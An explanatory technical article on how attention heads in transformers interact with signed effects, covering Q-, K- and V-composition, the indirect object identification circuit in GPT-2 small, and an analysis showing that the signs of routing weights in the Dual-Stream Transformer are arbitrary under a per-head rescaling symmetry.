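# Signed interactions between attention heads across the layers of transformers

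## Attention heads and the paths between them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, or logit, to every token that might come next. It has one vector of numbers for each token position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. A layer normally has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

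An attention head in a later layer operates on vectors that earlier heads have already changed. It can pass on what an earlier head wrote, strengthen it, cancel it or reverse it. Each such interaction has a size and a sign. Researchers measure the sign in several ways, which do not always agree, but all of them build on the arithmetic of a single head and of the vector that the heads share.

### The residual stream

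That shared vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of it that most later work on attention heads adopts. No block overwrites the stream. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the vector at any point in the network is a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$ on entry to a given layer as

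$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ has added, where $c$ is a head or part of a feed-forward block in an earlier layer. Some newer models have no position term in the stream. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries.

The residual stream does no processing of its own, so anything a component adds stays there until another component adds something that cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, one can also follow what a single component adds separately through the later matrices that multiply it.

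### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. From the stream it first computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position it is updating and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for each position it may look at, which in a language model means the current one and those before it. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

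where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to one. The head then computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the average by the output matrix $W_O$. The three steps collapse into one line:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

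Elhage and colleagues write the same thing as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$. The tensor product shows that $A$ mixes positions, whereas $W_O W_V$ acts on the contents of each vector. The attention pattern $A$ determines where a head reads, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, separately determines what it moves. The network computes $A$ afresh for every text, while $W_{OV}$ stays the same after training. If one records the attention patterns on a text and runs the model again with the patterns held at those values, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, provided the model has only attention heads and normalisation is left aside.

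The split also shows where a sign can come from. Attention weights are never negative, so only the OV matrix can invert a signal. Suppose an earlier head has added a vector $u$ at some position, and a later head at the same position puts all its attention there. If the later OV matrix maps $u$ to $0.5u$, the stream ends up with $1.5u$, a stronger signal. If it maps $u$ to $-u$, the two writes cancel. If it maps $u$ to $-2u$, the stream ends up with $-u$, the opposite of the original. Real OV matrices do all of these at once along different directions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling heads in trained models and suggest that these heads may clear space in the stream for later use. The heads attend mainly to their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions they write back a negative multiple of what they read.

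An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is 64 because the value projection reduces the stream to 64 numbers before the output projection expands them again. Each head therefore reads from one small slice of the stream and writes to another. Two heads hardly interact if their slices do not overlap.

Textbook accounts of attention tend to hide all this, because they stack the averaged values $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of the $H$ heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix. If one cuts that matrix into blocks, one block of columns per head, the multiplication becomes

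$$\left[W_O^{1},\, \dots,\, W_O^{H}\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the usual formula combines the heads in no other way.

The heads in a layer run in parallel. They all read the stream as it stood when the layer began, so a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers but not of other heads in its own. Writes from the same layer can still add up or cancel for whatever reads the stream afterwards. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads to pick the right one of two names. One head wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors. The other wrote mostly along their difference, right name minus wrong name, though its write also had a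 component along the sum. When the two heads' writes were added, the wrong name roughly cancelled and the right one grew.

### Three kinds of composition

Researchers call it composition when a later head uses an earlier head's output. The output can enter through the later head's queries, keys or values, which gives Q-, K- and V-composition respectively.

The matrix products that describe them follow from multiplying out the attention score. Write $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, so that the score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Let $h_1$ be the earlier head and $h_2$ the later one. Following Wang, split the stream at each position into what $h_1$ wrote, $W_{OV}^{h_1} u_i$ (where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average that $h_1$ took in), and everything else, $\bar{x}_i$. The score of $h_2$ then falls into four terms:

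$$\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} \bar{x}_j \;+\; \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} u_j \;+\; (W_{OV}^{h_1} u_i)^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} \bar{x}_j \;+\; (W_{OV}^{h_1} u_i)^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} u_j$$

The first term does not involve $h_1$. The middle two are K-composition and Q-composition. In the last, $h_1$ contributes to both the query and the key. Wang proves that the normalised strength of this two-sided route can never exceed that of either one-sided route, and so does not count it as a separate channel. V-composition does not appear in the score because the score does not use values. In V-composition, the OV matrices of the two heads are multiplied together.

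In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied one case of each kind in GPT-2 small. Each head is identified by its layer number and head number, both counted from zero.

| Kind | Where the earlier output enters | Matrix product | Case in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition | keys of the later head | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | previous-token head to induction head |
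| Q-composition | queries of the later head | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^\top W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | inhibition head 7.9 to name mover head 9.9 |
| V-composition | values of the later head | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | duplicate token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 |

K-composition is the best-known case. A previous-token head writes, at each position, information about the token before it. An induction head lets a model continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. It matches its query for the current token against keys computed from that information, so it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence and copies it. The normalised size of each product gives the composition score, an unsigned measure of how strongly two heads connect.

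Signs behave differently along these routes. Through queries and keys an earlier head can raise or lower the attention that a later head pays to some position, but the weights themselves stay at or above zero, and "negative" can only mean "less attention". Through values the signs multiply. Putting the output of $h_1$ into the equation for $h_2$ gives

$$\sum_k \left(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\right)_{ik}\, W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_k$$

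which has exactly the form of a single head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that looks two tokens back. Two heads that both invert a certain direction make a virtual head that copies it, provided that the first leaves the direction in a place where the second reads it.

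*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how quickly the number of terms grows. After two layers with one head each, where each head attends to a single position, the stream at one position is a sum of eight embedding terms, four for tokens and four for positions. Two of these terms, for one token and its position, have passed through the OV matrices of both heads. A third head could use any of the eight in its queries or keys. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs made up of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one. Each pair is a possible two-step virtual head, and longer chains are far more numerous.

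Whether models use virtual heads much is less certain. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, removing every virtual head at once only slightly changed the model's predictions, though they speculated that virtual heads would matter more in larger networks. Adhikari likewise found that a two-layer model with one head per layer relied mainly on queries and keys. Both are toy models, and the link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 shows that V-composition does occur in a model trained on ordinary text.

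### Layer normalisation and the standard tools

The equations so far leave out layer normalisation. Before a block reads the stream, this step subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, giving $\gamma (x - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division multiplies all writes in the stream by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their signs. However, it gives a write less effect when the rest of the stream is large, and it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

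Weights alone do not show what a head does on a given text, so researchers intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they remove a component's output and record how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version replaces the output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant. The paper instead uses mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts and so removes only the part that varies from text to text.

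Activation patching runs the model on one input while replacing a chosen internal value with its value on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Any change in the answer then comes from the information that differs between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which does this only along selected routes to separate a head's direct effect on a later component from its effect through other heads.

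Direct logit attribution, which needs no intervention, takes the dot product of a head's write with a token's output vector, the token's column in the unembedding matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The head pushes the token's score up if the result is positive and down if it is negative. The method leaves out the head's effects through later components, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) warn in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it gets less reliable the further a component is from the output.

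### A test case with two names

Much of the evidence on signed interactions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small is good at it. In a test on 100,000 such sentences Wang and colleagues found that it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads, among them previous-token and induction heads and these five classes:

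- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry that signal into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying when a researcher ablates the name movers, an example of the partial recovery that goes by the name of self-repair.
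- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to the names, but write against whichever name they attend to.

### Four meanings of "negative"

With these pieces in place, a "negative interaction" can be any of four things.

- It can be a routing weight below zero. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, built a model in which each head has its own block of the stream, its channel, and a table with one number for each ordered pair of heads scales what passes from channel to channel. A negative number subtracts one channel's content from another.
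- It can be less alignment than chance. Wang calls two heads "avoidant" when the directions that one writes to and the other reads from overlap clearly less than randomly turned ones would. The overlap itself has no sign, so avoidance means a weak connection and not an inhibiting one.
- It can be a negative direct effect on the output, as with heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the right name.
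- It can be opposition to another component under intervention. Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of a signal in an upstream component and measure what a downstream one contributes to the answer. If the contribution falls as the signal grows, the downstream component is a counterweight; if it rises, a relay.

Different ways of measuring a head's effect can disagree. A later head that exactly inverts an earlier head's write gets the same overlap in Wang's map as one that copies it, because the measure discards the sign. A pair in which one head cancels the other can therefore look strongly coupled rather than avoidant. A negative routing weight can help the right answer if a second inversion follows further along the path. In four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found components whose output weights clearly point to words for "true" or "false"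 but which, when the model ran normally, contributed nothing to its true-or-false verdict or worked against it. The inhibition heads of the IOI task reduce attention to a name, but they help the model reach the right answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the queries of the name movers, the right name lost much of its lead.

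## Models with one weight for each pair of heads

In an ordinary transformer, V-composition between two heads depends on the product of their OV matrices. The Dual-Stream Transformer, which Clayton Kerce and Alexis Fox of the Georgia Tech Research Institute published in March 2026, replaces that product with a single signed number. This number is learned in training and can be read from the weights without running the model. To make this possible, Kerce and Fox restrict which part of the stream each block writes to, how the model normalises the stream, and how a projection can combine heads.

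### Two streams, divided into channels

The model keeps two vectors at each token position instead of one. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and the context stream $x_e$ starts at zero. Each has $D$ entries, divided into $H$ channels of $d_h = D/H$ entries, one for each head. Head $h$ has channel $h$ in every layer.

A layer then works as follows:

1. Each head computes its queries and keys from the sum of the two streams, using ordinary dense matrices.
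2. It computes its values from the token stream alone.
3. It averages the values with its attention weights. The output projection combines the results of all the heads, and the layer adds them to the token stream.
4. The feed-forward block reads the sum of the two streams and adds its result to the context stream.

After the last layer the model adds the two streams together, normalises the sum and turns it into logits.

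Ordinary layer normalisation normalises the whole vector at once, so a single channel with very large entries shrinks all the others. The Dual-Stream model normalises each channel separately. In the formulas below, a hat marks a normalised channel, as in $\hat{x}^h$.

Kerce and Fox describe three arrangements of the stream. The first is the ordinary single stream, which they use for comparison. The second is the token-factored mode, which follows the steps above. In the third, the frozen token stream, attention no longer writes to $x_t$ but to $x_e$, as the feed-forward block does. Kerce and Fox (2026) explain in a companion paper of the same day, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, that "frozen" refers to the vector, not the weights. Training still adjusts the embeddings, but within one run of the model the token stream is the same in the last layer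 as in the first.

When the token stream is frozen, every head computes its values from the original embeddings. No head can then take another head's output into its values, so V-composition cannot occur. Heads can still affect one another's attention, because queries and keys read both streams. In the token-factored mode, the token stream collects the outputs of earlier heads, and later heads can move them again. The feed-forward blocks never write to that stream, so it holds only embeddings and what heads have made from them.

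### Four ways to combine channels

Kerce and Fox let the value and output projections take one of four forms. In the table below, $x^j$ is a projection's input channel $j$ and $y^i$ is its output channel $i$. $W_i$ and $W_{ij}$ are $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, and $m_{ij}$ is a number. The last column gives the count for 6 heads and 516 dimensions, or 86 dimensions per channel.

| Strategy | Output channel | Number of weights | 6 heads, 516 dimensions |
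|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $y^i = x^i$ | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | $y^i = W_i\, x^i$ | $H d_h^2$ | 44,376 |
| Kronecker | $y^i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, x^j$ | $H^2$ | 36 |
| Dense | $y^i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x^j$ | $D^2$ | 266,256 |

With identity or independent mixing, nothing passes from one channel to another inside the projection. Dense mixing is what an ordinary transformer does, and at this size it has 7,396 weights for each ordered pair of channels. Kronecker mixing has one. Its name comes from the Kronecker product, which builds the full projection out of a small table $M$ of routing weights:

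$$M \otimes I_{d_h} = \begin{bmatrix} m_{11} I & \cdots & m_{1H} I \\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ m_{H1} I & \cdots & m_{HH} I \end{bmatrix}$$

Each block is the identity matrix times one number. Each entry of channel $j$ can therefore affect only the matching entry of channel $i$, and the weight is the same for every entry. A Kronecker projection can scale a channel's contents, reverse their sign and add them to another channel, but it cannot rotate them or treat one direction differently from the others. A model with six layers and six heads has two six-by-six tables of these weights in each layer, or 432 routing weights in all.

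Kerce and Fox present the four strategies as a nested series, from identity through independent and Kronecker to dense. The order is right as a ranking of how much the heads can exchange, but the set of independent matrices is not inside the Kronecker set, because an independent projection can rotate the contents of a channel and a Kronecker projection can't. A Kronecker projection can instead move content between channels, which an independent one can't. The two sets share only the matrices that multiply each channel by its own number.

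### Reading a routing table

Kerce and Fox print the learned tables as coloured grids, one for the values and one for the outputs of each layer. Their caption describes cell $(i, j)$ as the routing from head $j$ to head $i$, but the two kinds of table have different functions, and "head" is shorthand in both.

Write $v_{hj}$ for a cell of the value table and $o_{ih}$ for a cell of the output table, and let $A^h$ be the attention pattern of head $h$. In the token-factored mode, one layer of attention changes channel $i$ of the token stream to

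$$x_t^i + \sum_h o_{ih}\, A^h \sum_j v_{hj}\, \hat{x}_t^{\,j}$$

The value table acts before any head in the layer has produced output. Its cell $(i, j)$ sets how much of channel $j$ goes into the values of head $i$, so head $i$ receives what the embedding and earlier layers have left in that channel. The output table acts after attention. Its cell $(i, j)$ sets how much of head $j$'s result the layer adds to channel $i$, where heads in later layers may read it. Head $i$ of the same layer receives none of this result because it has already computed its own.

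Suppose that head 2 has a value weight of 1 for its own channel, channel 2, −0.5 for channel 1 and zero for the rest. It then averages channel 2 minus half of channel 1 over the positions it attends to. If the output weight from head 2 to channel 3 is 2, channel 3 gains twice this average, which is 2 times channel 2 minus channel 1, averaged over the same positions. The coefficients 2 and −1 are path weights. The path weight from channel $j$ through head $h$ to channel $i$ is the product $o_{ih} v_{hj}$ of the two routing weights along that path.

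Kerce and Fox colour positive cells red and negative cells blue. They describe positive weights as excitatory, amplifying the source's content, and negative weights as inhibitory, suppressing or inverting it. But a positive weight amplifies the content only if it is larger than one. A weight of 0.3 passes on only 30% of it.

Both tables belong to one layer, so linking a head in layer 1 with a head in layer 4 takes at least two cells, an output cell in layer 1 and a value cell in layer 4. The channel between them also holds what every other head has written there. An output table that mixes channels weakens the tie between a channel and "its" head, because all six heads can write to all six channels. This makes it hard to support Kerce and Fox's conclusion that heads which resolve coreference (which earlier word a pronoun stands for) in later layers receive strong routing weights from syntactic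 heads in earlier layers. No single cell could show such a connection, and the coreference specialist they name comes from a model with independent mixing, in which no weights connect different heads' channels.

The stream mode also changes what the value table means. With a frozen token stream, channel $j$ holds the $j$th block of the token's embedding in every layer, and a value cell sets how much of that block head $i$ reads, without involving head $j$. Only the output table then involves anything a head has computed.

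Two heads can still interact when the cell for their pair is near zero. Queries and keys stay dense, so an earlier head can change where a later head attends through matrices that can't be reduced to a single number. In the configuration that Kerce and Fox recommend, the feed-forward blocks are also dense. They can transform one head's output and pass it through the context stream to the queries and keys of all later heads.

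### What the restriction costs

To measure the drop in performance, Kerce and Fox trained four models of about 23 to 29 million parameters for three passes over a corpus of grade-school teaching texts. All four had a frozen token stream and a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives each model's validation loss, an average penalty that is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in text held back from training.

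| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward blocks | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The percentages understate the change in the predictions because loss is a logarithm. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the Kronecker model's perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss) is about 6% higher than the dense model's, and the fully independent model's is about 22% higher.

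The Kronecker model did slightly better than the one with independent attention, even though it has far fewer weights in each projection. A little exchange between heads may help a model more than a separate matrix for each head. The gap is only 0.02, and the table gives one value per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs. The order was the same with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, at 1.80 for dense, 1.84 for Kronecker and 1.87 for independent attention.

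Part of the drop in performance may come from the model's smaller size. At 516 dimensions and six layers, replacing the dense value and output projections with Kronecker ones removes about 3.2 million of the model's 29 million weights. Kerce and Fox do not compare the Kronecker model with a dense model of the same size, so their figures combine the effects of the restriction and of having fewer weights.

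The dense baseline in this comparison is not an ordinary transformer, because its token stream is frozen. In the companion paper, Kerce and Fox measured the effect of freezing by itself. They trained four models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The loss was 1.811 for a standard transformer and 1.840, or 1.6% higher, for a dense model with a frozen stream. It was 1.906 with independent attention (5.2% above the standard model) and 2.102 with full independence (16% above). None of the four models used Kronecker mixing, so the increase in loss from an ordinary transformer to a Kronecker model is still unknown, though it is probably more than 2.5%.

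Stricter separation did not always make the models easier to divide into parts with separate functions. Kerce and Fox used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", in which "it" more plausibly means the key. They found the heads whose attention to the right word depended most on word order, disabled them, and measured how much the remaining preference for the right word fell. It fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the model with independent attention, 0.30 in the standard transformer and 0.67 in the fully independent model. They take the small fall with independent attention as evidence that the heads in that model have separate functions. But that model had hardly any preference for the right word to begin with. Its average difference in attention between the right word and the wrong one fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, while in the fully independent model it fell from 0.0201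 to 0.0068.

### The number of heads

A routing table is more informative if the heads that it connects do different things. Kerce and Fox therefore varied the number of heads and measured how much their attention patterns differed. They averaged each head's pattern over a set of evaluation texts and flattened it into one long vector $a_h$. The head specialisation score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

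$$\mathrm{HSS} = \frac{1}{H(H-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \frac{a_i \cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert a_j \rVert}\right)$$

The score is 0 if all heads attend in the same way and 1 if no two heads' attention patterns overlap. It rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16, and the models' performance improved modestly. Kerce and Fox recommend at least 8 heads, each with at least 32 dimensions.

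The score covers only where heads attend, so two heads with the same attention pattern would count as identical even if they had opposite effects on the residual stream. Averaging over texts also favours differences in position, such as between a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the start of the text. Heads that follow the meaning of words attend to different positions in each text, so their averages blur and may look alike. The table also grows with the square of the number of heads, from 36 cells for 6 heads to 256 for 16.

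Coreference is a more direct test of what heads do, and its evidence for specialisation is mixed. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, head 3 of layer 4 in the independent-attention model attends most strongly to the right word in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for the dense model's heads. In the companion paper, the same head again scores 48.3%, but the best head of the standard transformer reaches 46.9%. Kerce and Fox point out that the good heads are close together in layers 3 and 4 of their model and scattered in the standard one. However, the best heads of the two models perform almost equally well, and the test has only 29 cases.

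### Which model the published tables describe

It is unclear which model produced the published routing weights. The tables have six rows and six columns, but the base configuration in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* has eight heads, so the tables must come from a different configuration. The caption does not give the stream mode. The validation losses come from models with a frozen token stream, so the tables might too.

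The companion paper's appendix suggests the opposite. It gives the token-factored mode Kronecker value and output projections, and the frozen mode identity projections. A frozen model of that kind has no routing weights to print, so the tables would have to come from a token-factored model. But the loss comparison above lists Kronecker, independent and dense attention as three versions of the frozen mode, with three different losses. If the value and output projections were all identities, those versions could differ only in their queries and keys, which the algorithm in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* keeps dense. The two papers therefore cannot be describing the same frozen mode.

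The paper also omits the starting values of the routing weights, though it lists the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and hardware. Kerce and Fox report weights close to one in the first two layers and much larger ones, up to about 3.5, in the last two. The early layers' weights may have changed little in training if they started at one, whereas the model must have learned those values if they started near zero. The trained models would settle both points, but the paper has only a placeholder where the address of its code and models should be.

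A follow-up paper by one of the same researchers has no table of routing weights to compare with the first table. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) describes models with a frozen token stream, six layers and six heads, trained on grade-school text. In these models the values come from both streams, so a head can again use what earlier heads wrote, and a dense output matrix combines the heads.

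The follow-up tests whether separate streams are enough to expose what each head does. Kerce compared two models that differed only in their training objective. One had an extra loss that made every layer predict the next token, and the other had a loss at the final layer only. Ablating two heads in the last layer lowered the probability of a correctly capitalised word by 11.4% in the model with the extra loss and by 2.1% in the other, over eight test cases. Without that loss, the frozen stream left most of the effect hidden. The largest ratio Kerce reports between the models, 23 to 1, is much weaker evidence. It comes from 50 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, where ablation changed the right answer's probability by an average of 1.15% in one model and 0.05% in the other, and both confidence intervals include zero.

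## What the sign of a routing weight means

Kerce and Fox interpret a positive cell in their routing tables as amplifying what it carries, and a negative cell as suppressing or inverting it. They do not test this interpretation, but their published equations are enough to do so. The derivation below, which appears in neither of their papers, shows that reversing the sign of a cell, along with the signs of certain other cells, changes nothing the model computes.

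### Cells and paths

In the token-factored mode, a value cell $v_{hj}$ and an output cell $o_{ih}$ affect what a layer writes only through their product, the path weight from channel $j$ through head $h$ to channel $i$. Now choose one head $h$ and any number $c$ other than zero. Multiply the head's whole row of the value table by $c$, and divide its whole column of the output table by $c$. Every path weight through the head stays the same:

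$$\frac{o_{ih}}{c} \cdot c\, v_{hj} = o_{ih}\, v_{hj}$$

The attention pattern $A^h$ also stays the same, because the queries and keys come from other matrices. The layer's output is therefore unchanged, and so are the logits for any text. Since $c$ can be −1, all the cells of a head can change colour at once.

Suppose head 1 reads channel 1 with weight 1 and channel 2 with weight −0.5. The layer then adds the head's result to channel 1 with weight 1 and to channel 2 with weight −2. The cells $v_{12} = -0.5$ and $o_{21} = -2$ are both inhibitory in Kerce and Fox's reading. But the path from channel 2 through head 1 and back to channel 2 multiplies these two weights, so its weight is +1.

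| Path through head 1 | Original cells | Cells after the flip | Path weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 to channel 1 | 1 × 1 | (−1) × (−1) | 1 |
| Channel 2 to channel 1 | 1 × (−0.5) | (−1) × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Channel 1 to channel 2 | (−2) × 1 | 2 × (−1) | −2 |
| Channel 2 to channel 2 | (−2) × (−0.5) | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

The flip makes both "inhibitory" cells positive and both "excitatory" cells negative without changing the model. With $c = 10$ instead, the two cells would be −5 and −0.2, so the size of a single cell is just as arbitrary as its sign. This also matters for any claim about how strength changes with depth.

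One can independently flip each of the 36 heads in a model with six layers of six heads, so the model has 2³⁶ colourings, or about 69 billion. If a head's twelve cells are all blue, all 36 of its path weights are positive.

Some information in the colours survives a flip, because a flip changes the sign of every cell in a row of the value table and so can't change whether two cells in that row have the same sign. If a row has five red cells and one blue one, the head reads one channel with the opposite sign from the other five. The same goes for a column of the output table. If a head has no zero cells and any negative path weight, it has at least six, because each value cell and each output cell takes part in six paths.

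### Why the flip is possible

Other models have the same kind of ambiguity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its function the same. In an ordinary attention head, one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change by multiplying the output matrix by the inverse. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the two matrices. This is one reason researchers work with that product, the OV matrix, rather than its two factors.

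No nonlinear function comes between a head's value and output projections. Attention only averages the values, so flipping the sign of both projections leaves the head's output unchanged. The optional gate that Kerce and Fox describe, which multiplies a head's result by a number between 0 and 1, does not prevent this flip. A ReLU would prevent it because it sets negative numbers to zero. As Zhao and colleagues explain, only positive factors can be moved between the two matrices around a ReLU, so the sign of a weight going into a ReLU unit has a meaning of its own.

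Kronecker mixing greatly reduces the ambiguity. An ordinary head with 86 dimensions can absorb any invertible 86-by-86 matrix, which has 7,396 free numbers. In a Kronecker projection, every block must remain a single number times the identity matrix, so each head can change only by the factor $c$. Reading path weights instead of cells removes this remaining ambiguity, but requires looking at 36 numbers per head instead of 12.

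### What initialisation could settle

The signs in the published tables could still be comparable because of how training began. If every cell starts at 1, all heads start with the same sign convention, and a cell ends up negative only if it crossed zero during training. Starting from an identity matrix would have a similar effect. Each head would begin with a positive weight for its own channel, and one could read its other signs relative to that weight as long as that weight stayed positive.

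If the starting values were instead random and centred on zero, each cell would end up red half the time and blue half the time over many runs, whatever the model had learned. Every possible start is as likely as the same start with one head's sign flipped, and training both on the same data gives the same result except that the head's sign is still flipped. This holds for AdamW, the optimiser that Kerce and Fox used, because its steps change sign when the gradients do.

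The weights close to one in the first two layers are a clue to the unreported starting values. If all the cells in these layers are positive, a random start would have had to leave all twelve of their heads unflipped. The chance of that is 1 in 4,096, so a positive start seems much more likely.

Whether cells keep the sign they start with is a separate matter. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, trained a transformer language model from scratch and tracked the share of weights whose sign differed from the initial one. The share rose early in training but typically stayed well below half. A weight has to pass close to zero to change its sign, and few weights come that close. Sakai and Ichikawa turn this into a bound. Let $h$ be the probability that a weight gets near zero at all, and $g$ an upper limit on the probability that it comes back after moving away again. If single training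 steps are not too large, the probability of $k$ or more complete sign changes is at most

$$h\, g^{\,k-1}$$

plus a small allowance for the occasional oversized step.

This makes it plausible that most routing weights would stay positive if they started positive, though the Dual-Stream model is not a favourable case. Sakai and Ichikawa found that signs persist less in small models, with small batches and with a constant learning rate. They tested models from about 30 million weights to more than 10 billion, and both $h$ and $g$ fell as the models grew. Kerce and Fox's models, with 23 to 29 million weights, are slightly below that range, although their decaying learning rate favours persistence. Sakai and Ichikawa also studied ordinary weight matrices, whereas a routing weight scales an entire channel. Some routing weights in the last two layers reached about 3.5. If they started at 1, they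 moved by 2.5, more than twice the distance to zero, so other weights in those layers could easily have crossed zero.

Training can also affect the relative size of a head's two sets of cells. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They proved that for each attention head the quantity $V_h V_h^\top - O_h O_h^\top$ stays at its initial value, where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices. For a Kronecker head the same reasoning gives one constant number:

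$$\sum_j v_{hj}^2 - \sum_i o_{ih}^2$$

The start of training would then determine how a head's strength divides between its row and its column. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, eventually makes the two equal in length. Neither result may hold for the published tables, because Kerce and Fox trained with AdamW. When Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified version of Adam numerically, they found no such law except where each matrix is a single number. Even if the formula did apply, it could not determine a sign, because it contains only squares.

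A simpler solution would be a convention that scales each head so that its row and column have the same length, and flips it if necessary so that its largest value cell is positive. Zhao and colleagues describe work that similarly removes symmetries in other networks by choosing one representative from each set of equivalent weights. This also makes separately trained networks easier to compare.

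### From one layer to the next

A link between heads needs cells from two layers. In the appendix to the companion paper, Kerce and Fox compute values directly from the token stream, without normalising it first. In that version the arithmetic is exact. An earlier head $h$ writes to channel $k$ with weight $o^{(1)}_{kh}$, a later head $g$ reads that channel with weight $v^{(2)}_{gk}$, and the total over all channels is

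$$\sum_k v^{(2)}_{gk}\, o^{(1)}_{kh} = \left(V^{(2)} O^{(1)}\right)_{gh}$$

The later head's value matrix multiplies the earlier head's output matrix. The two layers don't have to be adjacent, because the residual stream keeps what the earlier head wrote, though any layers in between add further paths. A model with six layers of six heads has 540 pairs of heads in different layers.

Contributions from different channels can partly or fully cancel in the sum. Suppose the earlier head writes to two channels with weights 2 and 1, and the later head reads them with weights 0.5 and −1.5. The first channel contributes 1 and the second −1.5, so the total is −0.5. If the later head read the second channel with weight −1 instead, the total would be zero and it would receive nothing from the earlier head, even though all four weights are nonzero.

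Even this total has no fixed sign, because flipping either head reverses it. To get a number that flips cannot change, one has to follow the path from end to end, from a channel $j$ that the earlier head reads to a channel $i$ that the later head writes to:

$$o^{(2)}_{ig} \left(V^{(2)} O^{(1)}\right)_{gh} v^{(1)}_{hj}$$

A path can have a large routing weight even if the model doesn't use it, because the later head may never attend to a position where the earlier head has written anything relevant. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how neural networks work, discusses the same problem in ordinary transformers, where large weights can connect components that never interact on real data.

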